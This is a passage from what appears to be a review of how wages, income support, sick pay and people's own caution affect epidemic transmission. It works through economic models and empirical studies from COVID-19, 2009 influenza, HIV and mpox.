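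In *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, Garibaldi, Pissarides and Moen find that without a cure, people shield themselves too much in a "rat race", each hoping that others will catch the disease and bring about herd immunity. The epidemic can't end for good until the population passes the herd immunity threshold. Someone who stays at home for another month may escape infection, but somebody else will probably catch the disease instead, and everyone has to be careful for longer. If people expect a vaccine, Garibaldi and colleagues find that they shield too little, because an infection avoided now may never happen to anyone.

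## Work, wages and income support

The choice models above combine pay and pleasure into a single value of going out. Modelling pay separately shows how wages, sick pay and furlough schemes can change transmission. It also shows how the epidemic affects jobs, since people who fall ill or stay at home stop producing and spending.

### The cost of a day at home

Suppose a worker earns 100 a day and would get a benefit of 60 for staying at home, so a day at home costs 40. If catching the disease would cost the worker the equivalent of 8,000 in illness, risk of death and lost pay, it is better to stay at home when the daily risk of infection at work is above:

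(wage − benefit) / cost of infection = 40 / 8,000 = 0.5%

A benefit of 80 halves the cost of a day at home and lowers the threshold to 0.25%.

In the earlier example, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. We assume for now that all transmission happens at work. Workers are identical, and infected people keep working. The daily risk of infection at work is βI, which is 0.5% when prevalence is 1%. With a benefit of 60, everyone works below that prevalence, and Rt is 2.5. At that prevalence, workers are indifferent between working and staying home, as in Toxvaerd's model. The share who go to work settles at 40%, which holds Rt at one while nearly everyone is susceptible.

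| Daily benefit | Income lost by staying at home | Threshold daily risk | Prevalence at which Rt reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

The higher benefit halves infections and leaves work unchanged, since 40% of people go to work in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, 0.2% of people catch the disease each day, which costs an average of 16 per worker. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the cost is 8. The government pays an average of 48 per worker per day instead of 36, but the extra 12 is a transfer from taxpayers to workers rather than lost output.

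Halving everyone's lost income halves the prevalence at which Rt reaches one, even if the cost of infection varies from person to person, because the share who stay at home depends only on prevalence divided by lost income. The result does depend on how much transmission happens at work and on how people spend the income support, since someone paid to stay away from work may spend some of the money in places where infection also spreads, such as restaurants.

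### Infection through spending, work and other contact

Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2021), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, divide transmission into infections that people catch while spending money, while working, and in all other contact. With S and I as before, the transmission rate in their model is:

β = k1·cS·cI + k2·nS·nI + k3

Here cS and cI are the spending of susceptible and infected people relative to normal, nS and nI are their hours of work, and the three constants set the weight of each route. In normal times, spending and work each account for about a sixth of transmission, and other contact accounts for the remaining two-thirds.

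These weights limit how much economic decisions can reduce transmission. If everyone cuts spending and hours by 20%, infections through those two routes fall by 36%, but β falls by only 12%, lowering Rt from 2.5 to 2.2. Even if all spending and work stopped, Rt would be about 1.7, and the epidemic would grow until enough people were immune. The weights also weaken the benefit rule. If a sixth of transmission happens at work, a worker with a benefit of 60 stays at home only when prevalence is above 6%, rather than above 1%.

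In Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, people choose to work and buy less because they fear infection, and nobody is laid off. Their choices make the epidemic milder and the recession deeper. As in Farboodi and colleagues' model, people are still less cautious than would be best for society. Eichenbaum and colleagues represent containment as a tax on spending, and estimate that the best simple policy of this kind would deepen the recession and save roughly half a million American lives.

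Their follow-up, *Epidemics in the New Keynesian Model* (2020), treats COVID-19 as a fall in both the demand for goods and the supply of labour. They argue that this combination explains why consumption, investment and output in the United States all fell by roughly the same proportion, while prices fell slightly. Because demand falls too, workers who aren't afraid of the disease can lose hours when customers stay away out of fear.

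An economic model can include an epidemic without making transmission endogenous. In Ferraro and Peretto's *Market size, innovation, and the economic effects of an epidemic* (2025), infections shrink the workforce and spending, which discourages firms from developing new products. But wages and spending have no effect on contacts, so transmission changes only when the government intervenes.

### Sick pay and cash transfers

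Du, Zahn and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling dynamic disease-behavior feedbacks for improved epidemic prediction and response*, simulate people who repeatedly choose between working and staying at home. The average person earns $180 a day. Someone at ordinary medical risk would pay about $2,000 a day to avoid being infected, and a vulnerable person three times as much. Infected people also dislike working, because of their symptoms or other people's disapproval.

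In a model by Du and colleagues, prevalence peaks at 24.1% if 75% of people always work. When people choose for themselves, it peaks at 13.7%, although the share working never falls below 60%. Fixing the share at 72%, the average over the year when people choose, still gives a peak of 22.5%. Choice lowers the peak further because the people who stay at home early in the epidemic are mostly infected, so their absence prevents the most transmission, and later they also include susceptible people avoiding the peak.

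They then compared policies that start 20 days after the first infection and last four months:

- Keeping a random 50% of people at home lowers the peak to 3.6%, and keeping 70% at home lowers it to 2.1%.
- Paying everyone half the average wage lowers it to 4.8%, because people who are less desperate for income take fewer risks.
- Paying the same amount only to people who stay at home lowers it to 2.7%.

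Paid sick leave does less to reduce infections than the cash transfers, but it keeps about 70% of people at work, compared with 50–60% under payments to everyone. Infected people stay at home, which makes work safer, so susceptible people go to work.

Du and colleagues find that restrictions are the cheapest way to cut the peak. Reducing it to a third costs about $40 per person per day with restrictions and almost $120 with payments to everyone. However, they count the payments as a cost, along with lost wages, and for the economy as a whole most of that $120 is a transfer between people. They also describe generous sick pay as cheaper than no policy, but by their own figures it costs more, at $19 per person per day compared with $13.

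The advantage of sick pay depends on the assumption that everyone knows whether they are infected and follows the rules. Sick pay can't keep infected people at home if they feel well and haven't been tested.

### Hiring and layoffs

Job search and matching models describe how unemployed workers and firms with vacancies find each other. Hiring takes time and money, so an employer who expects a crisis to be short may keep workers who are temporarily unproductive. *Twin Peaks* (Bradley, Ruggieri and Spencer, 2020) combines such a model with an SIR model of the UK.

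In Bradley and colleagues' model, each worker and employer jointly decide whether the worker comes in or does only the tasks that can be done at home. Going out to work raises the worker's infection risk. Infected workers produce nothing, so the epidemic makes a job less valuable to both sides, which lowers wages and discourages firms from advertising vacancies. Bradley and colleagues estimate that, without government policy, the epidemic would reduce output over five years by about 2.4%.

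They describe the decisions of workers and firms as crucial for the infection rate, but by their own numbers Rt would hardly change even if every worker stayed at home. They use an Italian estimate that only 2.4% of infections happened at work, which means that going out to work raises a person's risk by about 4%. That estimate may be too low, since infections are hard to trace and Italy had closed many workplaces. If it were higher, wages and benefits would affect the epidemic much more.

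Lockdown has a larger effect in the model because it also reduces social contact. It closes 63% of workplaces, a figure that Bradley and colleagues take from mobile phone data, and cuts other transmission by 42%. That lowers the reproduction number from 2.4 to about 1.4, so infections still grow, but more slowly. A six-month lockdown ends before infections peak, and many people die afterwards. A twelve-month lockdown ends the first wave, but a second follows because many people are still susceptible.

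Firms keep most of their workers through a short lockdown, and output recovers quickly afterwards. In a long lockdown, they lay off more people at the start. Some of those workers move to jobs that are still open, which limits the loss of output during the lockdown but slows the recovery. Low-paid workers are the most likely to lose their jobs, while the best paid face no extra risk.

Bradley and colleagues recommend a furlough scheme that lets workers take another job while keeping their old one. The UK's scheme, which paid 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month, eventually allowed this. Bradley and colleagues did not simulate their proposal, and its effect on infections is unclear because a furloughed worker who takes a supermarket job earns and produces but no longer stays at home.

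*The gig economy during an epidemic* (Morsky, Meadows and colleagues, 2025) adds a second labour market for short-term work through platforms such as Uber. The transmission rate depends only on whether the susceptible person has a formal job (0.40 per day), gig work (0.38) or no job (0.36), so infection spreads more slowly when people move out of formal jobs. Nobody in the model avoids work out of fear. Employers pay sick formal workers but not sick gig workers, so an epidemic makes formal jobs less profitable and shifts hiring towards gig work. In the long run, formal employment and wages are lower than before the disease arrived, and unemployment is higher.

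In Morsky and colleagues' model, raising unemployment benefit by 5% reduces infections because more people are out of work. Raising the non-wage benefits of gig work, such as access to health insurance, by 5% reduces infections more. The effect of this second policy on unemployment is less clear. The researchers report in their results that it leads to higher unemployment than the first policy, but in their discussion they describe its impact on unemployment as minimal.

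The effect on infections must be small. People are infectious for 5 days and immune for 100 on average, so long-run prevalence would be 2.4% if everyone had a formal job and 2.1% if nobody worked at all. Morsky and colleagues also attribute a second wave, some months after the first, to people returning to formal jobs. But immunity that fades this quickly produces waves even without changes in employment. With the transmission rate fixed at 0.40, infections still rise and fall in shrinking waves about five months apart. The assumption that gig work is safer is also doubtful. Morsky and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may face a high risk of infection.

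### Spending as the source of contact

In *Pandemics and Aggregate Demand*, Flaschel, Galanis and colleagues (2021) make all transmission depend on how busy the economy is. The transmission rate is β = β0·u, where u is capacity utilisation, or output divided by the stock of capital such as buildings and machines. Infections in turn reduce household spending, so output growth falls as prevalence rises. People in the model don't explicitly weigh up risks, although they show that individual behaviour could produce the same equations.

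If nearly everyone is still susceptible, the model has a resting point where Rt is one:

u = γ/β0

I = δ(ū − u)/α

Here ū is normal utilisation, α measures how strongly infections reduce output growth, and δ measures how strongly investment responds to utilisation. With the paper's numbers, utilisation settles at about a third of normal, with 1.7% of people infectious. If infections reduce spending more, prevalence is lower but utilisation is the same. Similarly, greater responsiveness lowers deaths but not the cut in contacts people need to make.

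The economy and the epidemic approach this point in shrinking waves. Infections affect the growth rate of output rather than its level, so activity keeps falling for a while after infections peak and recovers only gradually. With the paper's parameter values, the waves occur when R0 is above 1.04. In the full model, the resting point gradually disappears as people become immune, and the waves end after the population reaches herd immunity, around day 300.

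Flaschel and colleagues compare this with a lockdown that starts when 1% of people are infectious, caps utilisation at 20% of normal, and ends when only 0.01% are infectious. The lockdown makes the first wave much smaller and the slump slightly deeper but shorter. Cutting contacts by 30% without restricting the economy makes little difference, because R0 is 3 and contacts would have to fall by two-thirds to stop the epidemic growing. They conclude that a trade-off between lives and livelihoods is doubtful.

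The economic half of that conclusion is weak. Utilisation can recover because capital shrinks, even if output doesn't grow back. At the resting point, the chosen parameter values imply that output and capital both fall by more than 4% a day, which no economy could survive for long. Flaschel and colleagues chose α and δ rather than estimating them from data, and they say the model isn't meant to describe any particular country. It shows how spending and infection can produce waves together, but it can't show how much output a lockdown saves or loses.

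Flaschel and colleagues extend their model to track the share of national income that goes to wages. This share falls by 7 or 8 percentage points in an uncontrolled epidemic, and lockdowns tend to make the fall larger. Unemployment insurance or direct payments can reduce the fall. But wages don't affect spending or contacts in this version, and Flaschel and colleagues assume that everyone obeys the rules. Income support therefore protects workers in their model but can't change transmission, either by helping people stay at home or by giving them more to spend.

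### Economic support in nine European countries

Chudik, Pesaran and Rebucci (2022), in *Social Distancing, Vaccination and Evolution of COVID-19 Transmission Rates in Europe*, include the effect of income on staying at home and try to measure it. They start from a rule much like the worked example. Someone who stays at home loses the part of the wage that the government doesn't replace, and also puts up with the inconvenience of isolation. Someone who goes out risks being ill and losing the whole wage. The comparison they print counts the wage twice, because it measures the two losses from different starting points. Corrected, it tells a person to stay at home if:

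risk × (wage + cost of illness) > (wage − support) + inconvenience

The error doesn't change the direction of the effect, but it makes the effect look much smaller than it is. In the worked example, the printed version would lower the threshold from 1.75% to 1.5% when the benefit rises from 60 to 80, instead of halving it. In this framework, sick people lose pay, but infection doesn't destroy jobs.

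Chudik and colleagues then estimated transmission from reported COVID-19 cases in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the UK. Their first sample runs from the start of each outbreak to 31 January 2021, before vaccination could have had much effect, and has 2,990 daily observations. They related β/γ, which is Rt without the effect of immunity, to three things measured ten days earlier:

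β/γ = 5.36 − 2.08 × stringency − 0.45 × support − 2.46 × fear

Stringency measures closures and restrictions, and support measures income support and debt relief. Both are University of Oxford indices that run from zero to one. Fear equals one when new cases average more than 0.2 per 100,000 people a day, and zero otherwise. The intercept, 5.36, is the estimate of R0.

Restrictions, economic support and fear are each not enough alone. The strictest possible restrictions alone would leave β/γ at 3.3, and the most generous support alone would leave it at 4.9. Restrictions and fear accounted for most of the fall in β/γ over the period. Using estimates from a longer sample, Chudik and colleagues calculate that restrictions lowered β/γ by an average of 1.3 and support by 0.2.

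The coefficient on support more than doubles in size, from −0.45 to −1.02, when the model gives each country its own R0. The table applies both sets of estimates to a country with average restrictions and enough cases to cause fear.

| Economic support | β/γ with one R0 for all countries | β/γ with a separate R0 for each country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 1.98 |
| Average | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Maximum | 1.14 | 0.96 |

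So the same data suggest that the most generous support would either have left infections growing or stopped their growth. In the longer sample, which runs to 30 November 2021 and adds vaccination and the Delta variant, the two estimates shrink to −0.30 and −0.55. The smaller one is no longer significant at the 5% level when the standard errors allow for correlation over time and between countries.

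An earlier version of the study, *COVID-19 Time-varying Reproduction Numbers Worldwide* (2021), reports that leaving out fear makes both lockdowns and support look more effective than they were. Including fear only partly solves the problem, because governments introduced closures and furlough schemes at about the same time in March 2020, just as people were becoming frightened. The fear variable equals one on 95% of days in the first sample, so it mostly separates the first few weeks from the rest. It will therefore also pick up any other change in those weeks, including changes in testing.

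After January 2021 there is little variation in income support to learn from. The index didn't change in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Portugal or Spain between February and November. It is also crude, because it gives the same income support score to any government that replaces at least half of lost pay, so it would not distinguish between benefits of 60 and 80 in the worked example.

The regression also treats the effects of support and restrictions as additive, so it can't test whether support makes people more likely to obey a lockdown. Support may work mainly in this way, since a furlough payment matters most to someone whose workplace has closed. Finally, the coefficient on support is a net effect, so if support helped some people to stay at home and gave others money to go out, the two effects would partly cancel.

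### Sick leave, cheap meals and employment

Studies of single policies avoid some of these problems. In April 2020, a US federal law gave many workers up to two weeks of paid sick leave for COVID-19. The law changed less in states that already required employers to offer sick pay. In *COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten the Curve in the United States* (2020), Stefan Pichler, Katherine Wen and Nicolas Ziebarth compared these states with the rest. They estimated that the law reduced confirmed cases by about 400 a day in each state where workers gained new rights, or roughly one case a day for every 1,300 newly covered workers.

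This comparison is better evidence for sick pay than the European panel is for income support in general, because both groups of states had lockdowns and frightened residents. It relies on the two groups otherwise following similar trends, which is open to question because the states with earlier sick pay laws included Washington and New Jersey, where large outbreaks began early.

Subsidies can also encourage contact. In August 2020, the UK's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of food and soft drinks in restaurants, up to £10 per person, from Monday to Wednesday. Thiemo Fetzer, in *Subsidising the Spread of COVID-19* (2022), found that areas with higher take-up had more new clusters of infection within a week of the scheme's start, and that infections there slowed within two weeks of its end. An earlier version of the paper attributed 8% to 17% of newly detected clusters to the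 scheme.

Restaurants may have been busier in places where people were less careful anyway, so Fetzer also used the weather. Areas where it rained at lunch or dinner time on discount days had fewer infections afterwards. Rain at other times of day, or on days without the discount, made no detectable difference. That pattern is hard to explain unless restaurant meals spread infection, so it is strong evidence that changing the price of going out can change transmission. It is weaker evidence of how much the scheme contributed to the national second wave that autumn.

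Few people stay at home to avoid seasonal flu, so influenza data can show how work affects contact with little interference from fear of infection. *The effects of employment on influenza rates* (2019), by Sara Markowitz, Erik Nesson and Joshua Robinson, compares US states over time. A rise of one percentage point in the employment rate was associated with an increase of more than 15% in outpatient visits for flu, with the strongest effects in retail and health care. A small change in employment could have such a large effect because small changes in Rt compound. If Rt is 1.4% higher for ten rounds of infection, the tenth round has 15% more cases. Some of the increase may instead reflect people with new jobs seeing a doctor more often, since many Americans get health insurance through work.

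In *Economic Activity and the Spread of Viral Diseases* (2016), Jérôme Adda reports a similar pattern in France, using 25 years of regional data on flu, gastroenteritis and chickenpox. These diseases spread faster when the economy was growing and when regions traded more with each other. Closing schools and public transport reduced infections, but for diseases this mild the closures cost more than they saved.

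### Workers who can't stay at home

Under the simple rule, low earners should stay at home at a lower risk than high earners. If the benefit replaces 60% of any wage, someone who earns 50 a day loses 20 by staying at home, while someone who earns 100 loses 40, so the lower earner should stay at home at half the risk. Chudik and colleagues reach the same conclusion for people with the same preferences and the same rate of support. But they also cite a survey study by Nicholas Papageorge and colleagues, which found that people with higher incomes changed their behaviour more, particularly among those who couldn't work from home.

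The rule goes wrong because it assumes that losing 20 is equally hard for everyone. The loss may cause someone without savings to miss a rent payment that someone with savings could still make. Du and colleagues allow for this by assuming that people who stop working must cut their consumption by 85% if they have low incomes and by 75% if they have high incomes. In their simulation, low-income people keep working in the early weeks, and their infections grow faster and peak higher. The difference in infections is also partly due to low-income people having more contacts at work and mixing mainly with each other.

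Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between weekly earnings and hours worked from home in UK data from before the pandemic, so better-paid workers could often avoid contact without losing pay. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which simulates the first wave in the New York metropolitan area, finds that low-income workers in customer-facing jobs face the hardest choice between health and income. In the simulation, the trade-off between infections and economic losses is similar whether people avoid contact out of fear or because of government orders.

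Unequal support can undo much of the effect of a generous benefit. In the worked example, a benefit of 80 for everyone holds Rt at one when prevalence is 0.5%. If only half of workers qualify and the rest get nothing, the supported half start to stay at home at 0.5%, but the others keep working until prevalence reaches 2.5%. With only the supported half at home, Rt is 1.25, and infections keep growing until about a fifth of the unsupported workers have caught the disease, when prevalence is about 1.6%. Covering 60% of workers instead of half would stop the growth at about 0.5%, cutting peak prevalence by about two-thirds. Paying more to those who already qualify would leave the unsupported half at work.

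## Evidence that people cut contacts when infection rises

Models with an endogenous transmission rate assume that contacts fall as infections or deaths rise. This is hard to test during a pandemic because governments usually impose restrictions just as people become frightened. Researchers have therefore compared places with similar epidemics but different rules, and studied diseases for which governments imposed few or no restrictions.

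In almost all countries, people reduced their movement well before formal restrictions began, according to *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic*. This suggests that the first response to COVID-19 did not depend entirely on orders, but timing alone can't show how much people would have reduced their movement without orders, or for how long.

### Neighbouring places with different rules

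In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million US businesses, mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and places of recreation. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March 2020 and the week of 12 April. A simple regression of visits on shelter-in-place orders suggests that the orders halved visits. But the epidemic was getting worse in the same weeks, so this estimate combines the effect of the orders with the effect of fear.

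To separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of people's own caution, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport, Iowa, was not. Visits fell steeply on both sides of such borders, but only about 7% further on the side with the order. The estimate is almost the same whether the comparison is with places that never had an order or with places that introduced one later. Visits fell by 8% when orders began and rose by 5% when they ended, and the difference in size is small enough to be due to chance. In a later update, they estimated effects of about 8% when states lifted orders in the summer of 2020 and 9% when some reimposed them that winter.

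Other patterns in the data suggest that people feared infection. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, even within a commuting zone. Taken at face value, this relationship would account for about half of the national fall. People also avoided crowds. By mid-April, visits were down by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses and by about 45% at the quietest fifth. In the summer, visits responded mainly to deaths in the previous two weeks, whereas in the winter total deaths since the start of the pandemic mattered more. Weitz and colleagues' model allows for responses to both recent and total deaths.

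Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, made a similar comparison between countries. Denmark announced a lockdown on 11 March 2020 and later closed shopping malls, hairdressers and restaurant dining rooms, while Sweden let most businesses stay open. The researchers used Danske Bank records to track the spending of 760,000 people in Denmark and 100,000 in Sweden until 5 April. They compared each day with the same weekday a year earlier, adjusted for the growth in spending before the epidemic, and weighted the Swedish customers to match the Danish ones by age, sex and income.

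Spending fell by 28.7% in Denmark, which had a shutdown, and by 24.8% in Sweden, which did not. If Sweden shows what would have happened in Denmark without the shutdown, the shutdown caused 3.9 percentage points of the Danish fall, or about a seventh. The gap is much larger than sampling error, and the two countries had similar stock market falls and support schemes. But private caution does not explain all of the Swedish fall, because Sweden limited public gatherings to 500 people on 11 March and 50 on 27 March, and the government advised people to work from home and see fewer friends.

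The shutdown affected young and old people differently. Spending by people under 30 fell by about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden, while spending by those aged 70 or over fell by about 5 points less in Denmark. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the shutdown reduced infections by stopping young people from going out, which made older people more willing to use shops and public transport. Choice models predict this response when infection becomes less common, but Andersen and colleagues infer it from differences between age groups and did not measure perceived risk.

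Neither comparison measures the full effect of government policy. Most US states closed schools within a few days of each other, so the closures affected visits almost equally on both sides of a border, and Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison does not capture that effect. Their 7% is only the effect of adding a shelter-in-place order.

### Larger estimates of the effect of orders

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, estimated the effect of restrictions on transmission. They recorded when 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, introduced each of seven kinds of restriction between January and May 2020. They inferred daily infections from reported cases and deaths, calculated Rt, and related it to the restrictions in force. In their model, each restriction multiplies Rt by a constant, which can vary somewhat between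 countries.

| Restriction | Estimated reduction in Rt | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people or fewer | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The four effects multiply, so together they reduce Rt by about 77% (0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23), enough to bring the average R0 of 3.3 down to about 0.8.

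Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), in *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic*, accounted for people's voluntary caution. Using data from US states between March and early June 2020, they first estimated how Google's measures of visits to workplaces, shops and transit stations depended on policies and on recent cases or deaths. They then estimated how the growth of cases two weeks later, and of deaths three weeks later, depended on visits, policies and recent cases or deaths. In their simulations without an order, cases grow faster, and people see the higher numbers and make fewer visits.

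"Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic in the U ..." estimates that without stay-at-home orders, the United States would have had 37% more cases by the start of June 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 6% to 63%. It estimates that keeping all businesses open would have led to about 40% more cases and deaths. It also estimates that policies caused more than half of the fall in visits.

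That share depends heavily on which information people are assumed to notice. The table shows, in percentage points, the fall in visits that Chernozhukov and colleagues attribute to all policies combined. The first estimate assumes that people respond only to cases in their own state, and the second assumes that they also respond to national cases.

| Type of visit | State cases only | State and national cases |
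|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 28 | 12 |
| Retail and recreation | 38 | 17 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 29 | 21 |
| Transit stations | 37 | 17 |

In the median state, transit use was about 50% below normal at its lowest point. Policies account for about three-quarters of that fall if the model leaves out national cases, but only about a third if it includes them. Most of the difference comes from school closures. About 80% of states closed their schools within a day or two of 15 March, just as the whole country became alarmed. Without national cases, the model attributes almost all of that week's change to the closures, and with them it attributes most of the change to national news. States varied too little to show which is right.

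Other analytic choices give an even smaller estimate of the effect of policy. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite an analysis of Google data by William Maloney and Temel Taskin, who attributed 40 points of a 60-point fall in workplace visits to case numbers and only about 8 points to policy.

### Why the estimates differ

As in the European regressions, an analysis that leaves out fear overestimates the effect of orders. Goolsbee and Syverson largely avoid this by comparing places in the same area and week. Brauner and colleagues have no similar control, and their equation relates Rt to mandatory restrictions without a term for people's reaction to infections or deaths. They tested for missing influences by leaving out one restriction at a time and by adding others from another dataset, and the results were stable. But fear rose at about the same time as the whole set of restrictions, so its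 effect would be harder to detect with these tests than that of a single missing restriction. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary changes may have reduced Rt and that their check can't provide certainty.

Orders also inform people about risk. Brauner and colleagues point out that closing schools may have persuaded the public that the pandemic was serious, and their method counts any resulting caution as an effect of the closure. This is correct in the sense that the closure caused the caution, but a second closure a year later might not make people more cautious, so the estimate may not apply to later waves.

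Information can also cross borders. In the United States, a county's stay-at-home order reduced movement in neighbouring counties by a third to a half as much as in the county itself, mainly where the counties shared local media. If business visits responded the same way, comparing neighbours across a border underestimates the effect of an order. A 7% gap between two neighbours would then correspond to a total effect of roughly 11% to 15% on the side with the order, which is still much smaller than the 60% fall.

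Another source of disagreement is that visits and spending are poor measures of risky contact. Mobile phone data can show that someone visited a restaurant, but not whether the windows were open, how close people sat or whether they wore masks. Private parties don't appear in data on businesses, and Andersen and colleagues' measure of spending includes online shopping. Goolsbee and Syverson found that restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30% and raised visits to food shops by 27%. Such a change can reduce transmission while leaving total visits almost the same, if an hour at a restaurant table is more dangerous than a short trip to a supermarket. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that requiring employees to wear masks hardly changed people's movements, but they estimate that a national requirement from 14 March would have cut deaths by about a third by the end of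 May.

Some of the disagreement between the studies disappears when their results are on the same scale. If transmission is proportional to the square of activity, as Atkeson and colleagues assume, a 7% fall in visits reduces transmission by 14%. Brauner and colleagues estimate that stay-at-home orders reduced it by 13% when other restrictions were already in place. The match is partly luck, because the data come from different countries and not all transmission happens in businesses. But it suggests that the larger disagreement is about school closures, business closures and limits on gatherings, which Goolsbee and Syverson's main estimate mostly leaves out.

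Even a small effect on contacts can matter for health. If Rt would be one without an order, and the order cuts transmission by 14%, then with γ at 0.2 infections fall by 2.8% a day. After a month they are less than half what they would have been. Deaths in Sweden rose to more than 40% above normal about a month after the Danish shutdown, while in Denmark they levelled off at about 5% above normal. Part of this gap is probably due to measures that have little direct effect on spending, such as Denmark's closure of primary schools.

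If people respond to deaths, a lasting order may save lives without any lasting fall in contacts. In the earlier example, where deaths hold steady at 6.6 per million a day, an order that cuts transmission by a further 20% at any level of deaths lowers the steady level to 5. As deaths fall, people become less cautious, by just enough to offset the order. A researcher who compared contacts in places with and without the order would conclude that it had done nothing, although it had prevented about a quarter of the deaths.

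Data on contacts over longer periods test this prediction only weakly. A systematic review, *The effect of different COVID-19 public health restrictions on mobility*, describes a comparison of countries with strict and standard restrictions. Over the first 30 days, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by 19.7 percentage points under strict rules and 14.8 under standard ones. By day 45, they had fallen by 26.7 points under strict rules and 31.4 under standard ones. People under strict rules may have relaxed because infections were lower, or because they were tired of the rules. The gap at day 45 became negligible when the analysis allowed six days for the restrictions to take effect.

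### Influenza in 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic was much milder than COVID-19, and most Americans never received an order to stay at home. In *Measured voluntary avoidance behaviour during the 2009 A/H1N1 epidemic*, Bayham, Kuminoff and colleagues (2015) estimated how much more time people spent at home as cases rose, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they do over 24 hours. People spent 2.4 more minutes a day at home for every 1,000 new cases that the CDC confirmed nationally that week (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.5 minutes). In the worst week, with 9,734 confirmed cases, that came to about 22 minutes a day. Snowstorms and other extreme weather kept people at home for an extra 34 minutes.

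They then simulated the epidemic in a city of 4.1 million people with an R0 of 1.4. The response lowered peak prevalence from 4.2% to 2.9% and the final share infected from 50% to about 42%. Such a small change in how people spend their days can have a large effect because, with an R0 as low as 1.4, a 29% cut in transmission is enough to stop an epidemic from growing.

The simulation assumes that a minute in public is equally risky wherever people spend it. As a check, Bayham and colleagues used the diaries to estimate how much time people of different ages spent near one another in each year from 2003 to 2012, comparing January to mid-April with mid-April to 20 December. 2009 was the only year in which contact patterns in the later period implied a significantly smaller epidemic than those in the earlier one. A simulated epidemic had a 33% lower peak with the 2009 patterns than with the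 average of the other years. This supports the regression result, although the 2009 recession may also have changed how people spent their time.

The response didn't follow medical risk closely. Bayham and colleagues found no evidence that people over 65 or parents increased their time at home more than others did. In central Mexico, an early focus of concern in the outbreak, people watched more television at home in April and May 2009, and the increase was greatest among children and wealthier households. Ignoring that response lowers the estimated transmissibility of the virus, a bias that Pant and colleagues also found for COVID-19.

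People can also respond before infection is common nearby. *Avoidance behaviors and negative psychological responses in the general population* (Lau, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 999 people in Hong Kong before H1N1 was spreading in the community. About three-quarters said they were avoiding going out, crowded places or hospitals. Hong Kong had been through the SARS outbreak of 2003, so people elsewhere may have been less alarmed by the same news. A response function based only on local infections would not capture this early caution.

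In mainland China, 43% of telephone survey respondents said they had avoided crowded places in the previous two weeks, according to *Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices (KAP) related to the Pandemic (H1N1) 2009*. People who thought they were at higher risk had about twice the odds of taking precautions, and precautions became less common over time. Surveys like this rely on self-reports, which may overstate the precautions people actually take.

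### HIV and mpox

HIV gives a longer record of voluntary responses. In *The Responsiveness of the Demand for Condoms to the Local Prevalence of AIDS*, Avner Ahituv, Joseph Hotz and Tomas Philipson (1996) used a national survey that followed young American adults through the 1980s. Condom use rose more in states where AIDS was more common, and this response grew over time. The pattern appeared both in comparisons between people and when the same people were followed over time. States with more AIDS probably also had more public health campaigns and news coverage, so the estimates may include the effect of that information as well as people's own weighing of the risk.

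AIDS usually appears years after infection with HIV, so people who responded to AIDS cases were responding to infections from years earlier. In the models with delays, a lag this long lets an epidemic grow far beyond its steady level before caution can slow it.

The response to HIV in sub-Saharan Africa appeared much weaker, although the virus was far more common there. Emily Oster's *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change* (2012) examines several possible reasons, including that places where people take more sexual risks tend to have more HIV, which hides any tendency for HIV to make people more careful. To avoid this bias, Oster used distance from the virus's origin, which affects how much HIV a region has but should not otherwise affect sexual behaviour. With this method, she found that people did reduce risky behaviour as HIV became more common. The same two-way causation between behaviour and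 infection makes restrictions look more effective than they are in the COVID-19 data.

Oster also found a larger response where people could otherwise expect to live longer, as the choice rule predicts. Suppose someone who catches HIV lives another ten years without treatment. A person who would otherwise have lived 40 more years loses 30, while a person who would have lived 20 more years loses 10. If both value a year of life equally, the second person has a third as much reason to avoid infection. So people with the same knowledge and preferences may respond very differently to the same prevalence, and a modeller can't safely apply the responsiveness estimated in one population to another. Oster found no evidence that people responded more where they knew more about HIV, although her measures of knowledge were limited.

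In the 2022 mpox outbreak, most cases outside Africa were among men who have sex with men. US health agencies gave advice, but the government did not order anyone to have fewer partners. Kevin Delaney, Travis Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 824 men online that August (*Strategies Adopted by Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men Who Have Sex with Men to Prevent Monkeypox virus Transmission*, 2022). About half said they had reduced their number of sex partners because of the outbreak, and about half said they had cut back on one-time encounters.

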